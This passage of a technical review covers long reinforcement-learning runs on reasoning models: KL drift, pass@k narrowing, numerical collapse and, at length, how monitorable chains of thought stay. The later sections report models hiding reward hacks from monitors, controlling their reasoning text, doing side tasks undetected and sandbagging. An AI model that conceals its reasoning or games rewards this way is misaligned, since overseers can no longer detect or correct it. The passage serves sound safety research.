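Adding up the final KL readings from each stage gives the correct total only if the stages move the model in independent directions. KL between language models also grows roughly with the square of a small change in their weights, so, as in the Gaussian case, steady movement in one direction makes the total larger than the sum of the readings. The nearly straight weight paths that Wang, Liu and colleagues found suggest larger totals, while the bends that Chen, Qian and colleagues found and NVIDIA's changes of data between runs suggest smaller ones. A team could measure the total directly by keeping a copy of the original SFT model and computing KL from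 it at every checkpoint.

Resets also weaken the penalty itself. With a fixed reference π₀, a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ × exp(r/β)

If training reached this optimum before each reset, every stage would reweight the policy by exp(r/β) again, so eight stages would equal one stage with a penalty an eighth as strong. For example, with β = 1, a model that is right 10% of the time would reach 23% after one stage and 99.7% after eight. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but a penalty with a moving reference still limits only how far the model moves within each stage, not overall.

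KL readings within a stage can also be inaccurate. *ProRL v2* estimates KL as half the squared log ratio, which would give 0.28 nats instead of the true 0.37 in the planning example near the start of the report. The K3 estimator is correct on average only when the responses come from the current model, but teams often make several updates on one batch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by reweighting the samples. Without a correction or a cap, a single token can make K3 spike. If the current model gives a token a thousandth of its reference probability, K3 is 992 nats for that token, which raises the average over an 8,000-token response by 0.12 nats.

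### Beyond 3,000 steps

NVIDIA's team continued training the 3,000-step *ProRL v2* model in two ways. One kept the original 16 rollouts per prompt, and the other, called BroRL, used 512. Both raised the length limit to 16,384 tokens. The scores come from *BroRL*, except those at 419 extra steps, which come from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

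| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Total extra rollouts | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
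| 512 | 419 | – | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

NVIDIA describes the 16-rollout run as stagnating and then degrading, but the decline is small, and the scores fit a plateau better than a collapse. Between 225 and 535 extra steps, the puzzle score fell by 0.65 points and the mathematics score by 0.06, while the code score kept rising. All three scores stayed above their levels at step 3,000.

After a similar number of rollouts, the model trained for 107 large steps scored higher than the one trained for 535 small steps, so the number of rollouts alone cannot explain the plateau. However, the larger batches also used a higher learning rate, and each version was trained only once. BroRL's advantage of 0.33 points was statistically significant on more than 10,000 problems, but the test accounts only for chance in answering the problems, not for variation between training runs.

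*BroRL* attributes the plateau to correct answers that the model fails to sample. Because probabilities sum to one, when GRPO raises the probability of sampled responses, it can lower the probability of a correct option that did not appear in the batch. A method with a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout is missing from 85% of groups of 16 rollouts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The paper proves, for a single update in a simplified model, that the harm to unsampled options shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

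If the theory holds for full responses, an uncommon but valid way of reasoning should survive better in groups of 512. Nobody has tested this prediction on reasoning form. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size and found almost no effect on performance, though they expected differences might appear in much larger batches.

Length is the only measure of the text itself in NVIDIA's comparison. The final BroRL model used about 4.5% fewer tokens on mathematics than the 16-rollout model, but it had also trained almost three times as long.

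### Narrowing, and NVIDIA's contrary reading

A model that loses uncommon solutions should become less likely to solve a problem within many attempts, even if its first attempt is correct more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is a proxy for the range of solutions a model can produce, but it doesn't measure whether the model keeps the reasoning structure it was taught.

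In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with 1,024 rollouts per step. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training continued. The base model had not undergone SFT, so the result shows narrowing over more steps but cannot show drift from a form taught by SFT.

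Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions when a model improves on some problems and almost stops solving others. Suppose it solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is 99.7%. If training changes the success rates to 85% and 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 42.5%, but pass@256 drops to 56%.

Falling entropy explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested, so examples from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

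NVIDIA argues that training for thousands of steps across several domains expands what a model can solve, whereas conventional runs last only a few hundred steps in one domain. It reports that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of steps of *ProRL* training, and that the model succeeded on some tasks where its starting policy always failed. The trained model's outputs also shared fewer word sequences with pre-training data, which NVIDIA takes as a sign of novelty. Less overlap indicates that the text changed, but not necessarily that the model found a new method.

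A question-by-question comparison supports the claim that the model gained new solutions, but not the claim that it gained more than it lost. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared *ProRL* models with their starting policy on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per model on each question, depending on the benchmark. Four of the researchers had also worked on *ProRL v2*.

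| Model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProRL* v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| *ProRL v2* | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Chance could account for some of the gains and losses, since a model that solves a problem very rarely may fail it even in a thousand attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and both models had a net loss of 127 questions. The later model had 12 more gains and 12 more losses than the earlier one, so longer training changed which questions the model could solve without reducing the net loss.

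Wu and colleagues also provide limited evidence of drift from the reasoning the model was taught. They measured the model's perplexity on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which had generated the starting policy's SFT examples. On competition problems that the model solved only before *ProRL* training, perplexity rose from 1.24 to 1.39, or about 0.11 nats per token. On problems from another benchmark that it solved only after training, perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Training therefore moved the model away from its teacher's reasoning on some problems and toward it on others. These figures exclude the majority of questions, which the model solved both before and after training, so they do not give the average drift.

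Entropy doesn't always reveal this kind of change. In some of the models Wu and colleagues tested, token choices became less certain on average while final answers became more concentrated. A reader might see more varied wording but fewer distinct answers.

Whether training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on where the model starts. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model after 200 steps of training on mathematics. It solved 51.0% of problems in a planning puzzle within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), up from 34.0%. The base model had rarely solved this puzzle on a single attempt. On most mathematics tests, pass@1024 fell. Adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

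Their analysis of solution strategies shows that the same training can remove some methods and promote others. For one programming problem, the base model's 16 responses used three strategies, and the trained model used only one of them, a form of binary search. For another problem, 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, while none of the base model's responses did.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase theory to reconcile the two readings. Early training strengthens solutions that already work, narrowing the range of solutions. Once those are near their maximum probability, a rarer but better solution can start to become more likely, but only if it receives a higher reward. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the common solution is always right, no alternative can score higher, so the reward gives no incentive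 to recover a lost method.

The data don't always follow the order the theory predicts, either. In the checkpoints Wu and colleagues tracked, coverage on two mathematics benchmarks rose at first but ended below its starting level.

### Performance against compute

Khatri and colleagues' compute law predicts pass rates but not reasoning form, and the same is true of its successors. Their models had undergone SFT on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, so the runs could have shown how reasoning form changes with compute. But the researchers tracked accuracy, entropy and how often responses hit the length limit, not whether the models kept the layout or order of steps they had been taught.

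The fits also leave out the period when the model's writing may change fastest. Khatri and colleagues usually start them after 1,500 GPU-hours, which is roughly the first pass through the data, or about 1,000 steps. In the training that Du and colleagues studied, most of the growth in formatting features ended well before that point. A smooth curve over the later steps could therefore still follow a sudden early change in how the model writes.

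*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends this work to the compute used before reinforcement learning. It finds that lower pre-training loss strongly predicts higher pass@1 at a given amount of RL compute. It measures compute in arithmetic operations instead of GPU-hours, which removes differences in hardware efficiency. For a 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps take about 160 GPU-hours, a hundredth of what NVIDIA used for the same number of steps on its 1.5-billion-parameter model.

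Cheng and colleagues come closest to connecting form with compute. They derive approximate compute laws from a mathematical model in which a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, training without a KL penalty concentrates the policy on whichever valid strategy was most likely at the start. A taught form would therefore become more common if it works and the policy already favours it. However, their fitted curves describe performance, not strategy use, and their accuracy in predicting later training varied with the data and the benchmark. They counted actual strategies only before and after training.

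### Numerical causes of collapse

Some collapses in long runs come from small numerical differences rather than from behaviour the reward favours. Teams usually generate rollouts with inference software and compute updates with different training software. The two give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights, so the model learns from responses generated by a slightly different policy. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes how this mismatch can destabilise training or make it collapse.

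Small errors can add up over a long response. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token response differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the direction is random, the errors mostly cancel and the typical difference is about 10%.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the standard number format for training. Switching to FP16, which rounds about eight times more finely, nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. Other fixes include reweighting or discarding the affected tokens, or making the training and inference programs compute identically.

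Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer in a more precise format raised the fitted ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this fix from their complete recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because other parts of the recipe already limited the damage from lower precision.

They also linked instability to responses hitting the length limit. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. Longer reasoning, itself a change in form, may have helped cause the collapse. In their final recipe, they stopped overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence to tell the model its time was up, and cut-offs stayed below 5% for most of the run.

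Numerical errors explain some collapses but not every failure in a long run. The looping in NVIDIA's Run 3 began after a change of data, and NVIDIA fixed it by adding a penalty rather than changing the numerical precision. The *ProRL v2* recipe included a correction for the mismatch between inference and training software, but its scores still levelled off after 3,000 steps. The rising-entropy collapses in search agents may have had other causes.

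## How readable reasoning stays to a monitor, from small models to frontier runs

Monitorability is how well a reader, often a second model, can predict specific things from a model's reasoning, such as whether the model cheated or whether a hint decided its answer. In most experiments, it rises during the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning and then changes little or declines. Measurements on small models track it over training steps. Those on frontier models cover whole training runs but lack compute figures, and neither set includes KL divergence from the starting policy.

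### Scoring the monitor

The usual score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a hint decides the answer in 100 responses and has no effect on another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, its score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is zero. A monitor that flags half the responses at random scores 0.25. A monitor that catches only a quarter of the real cases but never raises a false alarm also scores 0.25, though it is far more useful.

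In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju apply the score to questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. They can't observe which answers the hint changed, so they estimate the share it changed. If the model picks B in 20% of responses without the hint and 60% with it, the hint accounts for two-thirds of the B answers. A monitor that flags two-thirds of the B answers therefore has a true positive rate of 1, and one that flags half has a rate of 0.5 ÷ (2/3), or 0.75.

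This correction assumes that the monitor flags the right responses. In the same example, a monitor that flagged responses by coin toss would score 0.375 instead of 0.25. The researchers also exclude problems where the hint has no effect, so the set of problems behind the score changes between checkpoints. If a model becomes harder to mislead during training, its score can change even if the way it writes stays the same.

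The score is a loose proxy for reasoning structure, because the monitor checks whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning and treats it as a reason for the answer. A model could abandon its plan, or switch to another language the monitor can read, and still get a perfect score. It could also lose marks for not mentioning the hint, even if it carried out every planned step in order.

### Two small models over 800 steps

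Xiong and colleagues trained two models that had already learned long reasoning from examples, so the experiment starts from a supervised reasoning form. The models were Qwen3-4B and the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA also used as its starting policy. Training ran for 800 GRPO steps with a batch size of 128 and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 1.6 million rollouts if the batch size counts prompts. The reward was for a correct result, plus a tenth as much for keeping the reasoning inside its tags.

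The researchers compared several kinds of training data. The instruction-following data consists of prompts with constraints that a program can check. The gains below are averages over the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
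| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 |

The contrast between the two phases partly reflects how the researchers measured them. They measured the early gain up to the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, and the later gain from that same peak. The best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which makes the early gain look too large and the later one too small.

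Suppose the true score never changed, six checkpoints fell within the first 300 steps, and each measurement had a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the six scores would be about 0.04 above the true level on average. The score would then appear to rise by 0.04 and fall by 0.04, which is as large as the loss in the mathematics runs. The last column doesn't depend on the peak, and it shows an overall gain for every kind of training data.

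The runs also differ in how often they repeat their data. At 128 prompts per step, 800 steps cover the 5,000 mathematics problems about 20 times, but the combined set of 18,600 only about five and a half times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that diverse data becomes more valuable late in training, and less repetition could be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because the code and instruction-following runs repeated their problems as often as the mathematics runs and still gained a little after step 300.

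Some individual results showed the opposite. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on science questions and caused large drops on code and on a sandbagging test, in which the prompt gives the model a motive to hide what it knows.

According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that training on outcome rewards made reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains then levelled off. Seeing the same pattern in another company's models makes it less likely that the plateau in the table above comes only from how the table splits the training run.

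### Why the score rises

Falling entropy is one possible explanation, because it correlated strongly with monitorability in the medical test described earlier. A model that reasons in fewer ways may be easier to read.

Another possible explanation for higher monitorability is closer use of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues measured attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token draws on earlier text. In checkpoints with higher monitorability, both the reasoning and the answer had higher attention weights on the prompt, while the answer had lower weights on the reasoning.

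The hint is part of the prompt, so a model that draws more on the prompt is more likely to mention the hint. That would raise the score even if the reasoning had no more influence on the answer. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning looks faithful but did not produce the answer.

They therefore also altered the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores also did better on this test in most subjects. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed on mathematics but not consistently in other subjects. The test is better evidence of reliance on the reasoning than attention weights are, but it checks only whether the model copies the last line, not whether it uses the earlier steps.

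The choice of data could raise the score even late in training. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. The best scores were 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 in runs without instruction-following data. Long runs can therefore score above the plateau seen in the other runs.

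Accuracy was a poor guide to monitorability, so a team that tracked only benchmark scores would not know whether monitorability was rising or falling. Accuracy and monitorability were positively correlated in some subjects and negatively in others, and training the smaller model on instruction following alone made it considerably worse at other tasks.

Two further experiments trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics:

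| What varied | Setting | Average monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum response length in training | 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| | 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| | 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
| Difficulty of the problems | Easy | 0.39 |
| | Mixed | 0.36 |
| | Hard | 0.21 |

The effect of difficulty is largest on mathematics tests, where the score is 0.45 after training on easy problems and 0.06 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare on hard problems for training to sharpen the model's reasoning.

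That explanation is incomplete. The hard problems were those with 1 to 8 correct answers in 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average, about 36% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no correct answer and provide no signal. At four in 16, only 1% would. An easy problem that the model always solves never provides a signal. But the success counts came from another team's dataset, and the model in training may have solved the hard problems much less often.

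Variation between runs could also account for part of all these differences. Feng and colleagues' repeated training runs ended with widely different rates of admitting failure, so the smaller gaps here, such as 0.36 against 0.34, might disappear with a different seed.

### Two frontier runs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitorability increased in the initial steps of two of the company's frontier training runs and then changed little.

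The measurements draw on 13 evaluations of three types. Some plant a hint or make a similar change and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others ask the monitor to predict a property of the output, such as whether the code games its tests. The third type, process evaluations, comes closest to measuring reasoning structure. Human experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems a proof could use, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. Even these evaluations could miss a change in structure if the model took the right steps in a different order or layout from the one it had learned.

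OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes from only two runs. If each run had a 50% chance of a clear decline, there would still be a 25% chance that neither showed one. At the usual 95% confidence level, two runs without a decline are compatible with declines in as many as 78% of runs. OpenAI also gives no compute figures, so readers cannot compare "current frontier scales" with, for example, the 100,000 GPU-hours of Khatri and colleagues' longest run.

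OpenAI had reasons to expect a decline. Length limits encourage a model to write down less of its reasoning. Outcome rewards can steer it away from lines of thought that tend to lead to low rewards, even when nothing penalises the text itself. Noise in the updates could also make the reasoning drift at random, much as admissions of failure did in Feng and colleagues' runs. But OpenAI also argues that a model should keep useful thoughts in its reasoning if training never punishes it for writing them. The flat curves therefore apply to training that doesn't score the reasoning text, and are only weak evidence about training that does.

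The December 2025 announcement listed pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computation a model uses when it answers) as scaling trends. The abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists only pretraining size and test-time compute. The omission does not retract the reinforcement learning finding, but it is consistent with the thin evidence for it.

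The pretraining result comes from more models. OpenAI trained a family of them across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then applied reinforcement learning to each on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more without writing it down. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were far from the trend.

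These results complicate plotting drift against total compute. The same extra compute might lower monitorability if a developer uses it for a larger model, leave monitorability roughly level if used for reinforcement learning, and raise it if used for longer reasoning at inference.

The benefit of longer reasoning is compatible with the table above, where a longer limit in training lowered the score. OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of models it had already trained, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the limit during training and so produced different models. A model can be easier to monitor when it thinks longer about a question, even if training with a tight limit would have taught it to write more informative reasoning. The length penalties that made reasoning more faithful in Qwen3-4B are consistent with Xiong and colleagues' result.

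### Control over the reasoning text

A monitor is less useful if the model can control what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little of this control, and presented that as reassuring.

By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Models' ability to reason without writing anything also improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and with some changes of architecture. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

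This forecast is compatible with the two flat training curves, because a model that can control its text well enough to hide its reasoning may not do so in ordinary use. The part of the forecast about unwritten reasoning also concerns pretraining and architecture, so it would hold even if longer reinforcement learning did no harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was also better than every other model at carrying out a side task without detection.

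Control does not rise with every new release. Mythos Preview came out about five months before Mythos 5.1 and matches or beats it on some of these tests. At Google, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model in October 2026, according to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Nobody could have noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

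### Illegible reasoning

The strongest challenge to the idea that drift levels off harmlessly is reasoning that readers can't understand. Sullivan and Koller describe models increasingly using non-standard and seemingly nonsensical language in their chains of thought. In their small-scale experiments, the novelty of the tasks seemed to drive this tendency. If that holds for larger runs, the number of training steps would matter less, and a frontier run that keeps adding harder tasks could become less legible long after an ordinary run had levelled off.

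Oddly worded reasoning can still be monitorable. A monitor can detect that a model used a hint if the reasoning mentions it once, even if the rest is garbled, while fluent reasoning can omit the hint entirely. When the monitor is itself a language model, it might also understand text that people can't, in which case the monitorability score would stay high even as the reasoning became unreadable to humans.

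The automated audit in Anthropic's system card checks for illegible and unfaithful reasoning. Mythos 5.1 shows slightly more of both than Claude Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These differences do not suggest that reasoning gets steadily worse from model to model. The audit compares finished models, which may have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, so it can't show when in training the illegible reasoning appeared.

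Anthropic does provide a curve across training for one feature of the reasoning: how often the model mentions that a grader will judge its work when the prompt contains nothing about grading. Another Claude model reads the full transcript of each training episode to check for such remarks. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long programming episodes already contained one. When Anthropic separated programming from other tasks and long episodes from short ones, the rate stayed roughly constant throughout training.

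That separation matters because the mix of episodes can change during training. Suppose a model mentions a grader in 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones. If the share of long episodes grows from 50% to 80%, the overall rate rises from 40% to 52%, even though the model's behavior within each group is unchanged. An aggregate monitorability curve could rise or fall for the same reason.

A curve can also be flat because the change happened before the run began. Anthropic's training data includes text generated by other models, and many developers use older models' output to teach new models to reason. A new model could therefore learn, during supervised training, a habit that an older model picked up during reinforcement learning. The habit would then appear in the new model's starting level and not as drift, much as KL divergence returns to zero when a team replaces the reference policy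 with the current one. Anthropic's figures don't show that the remarks about graders came from earlier models, but comparing each model only with its own starting policy could not rule this out.

### Direct pressure on the reasoning, and repair

Kaufmann and colleagues' framework predicts problems for monitoring when a penalty discourages a model from writing about cheating that still earns reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. In that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

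Anthropic has accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

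Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function receives would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so an audit of this size would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same audit would find it at most about 1% of the time. A more sensitive test would be to change the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the reward changes.

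Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, and sometimes think in the output. Training that penalises certain content in the output would then also discourage it in the reasoning. If so, keeping the reasoning out of the reward function would not fully protect it. Redwood offers this as a guess and has not tested it.

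Lost monitorability may be recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a further stage of training that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is the entropy of the answer, first without and then with knowledge of the reasoning. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the first term is 0.69 nats. If the reasoning always reveals which answer is coming, the second term is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The mutual information falls to zero if the same reasoning precedes both answers, because the two terms are then equal.

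Anwar and colleagues' method restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning. It also helped models whose reasoning nobody had degraded, and made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe behaviour. Sullivan and Koller had suggested from their theorem that developers cannot improve monitorability during this kind of training without hurting performance. But their theorem concerns how far the wording departs from human language, whereas Anwar and colleagues strengthen the link between the wording and what the model does.

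Mutual information does not require plain language. A model that wrote one meaningless word before the first answer and another before the second would score the full 0.69 nats, but a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing from those words. The improvement in judged monitorability suggests that the models did not use such a code.
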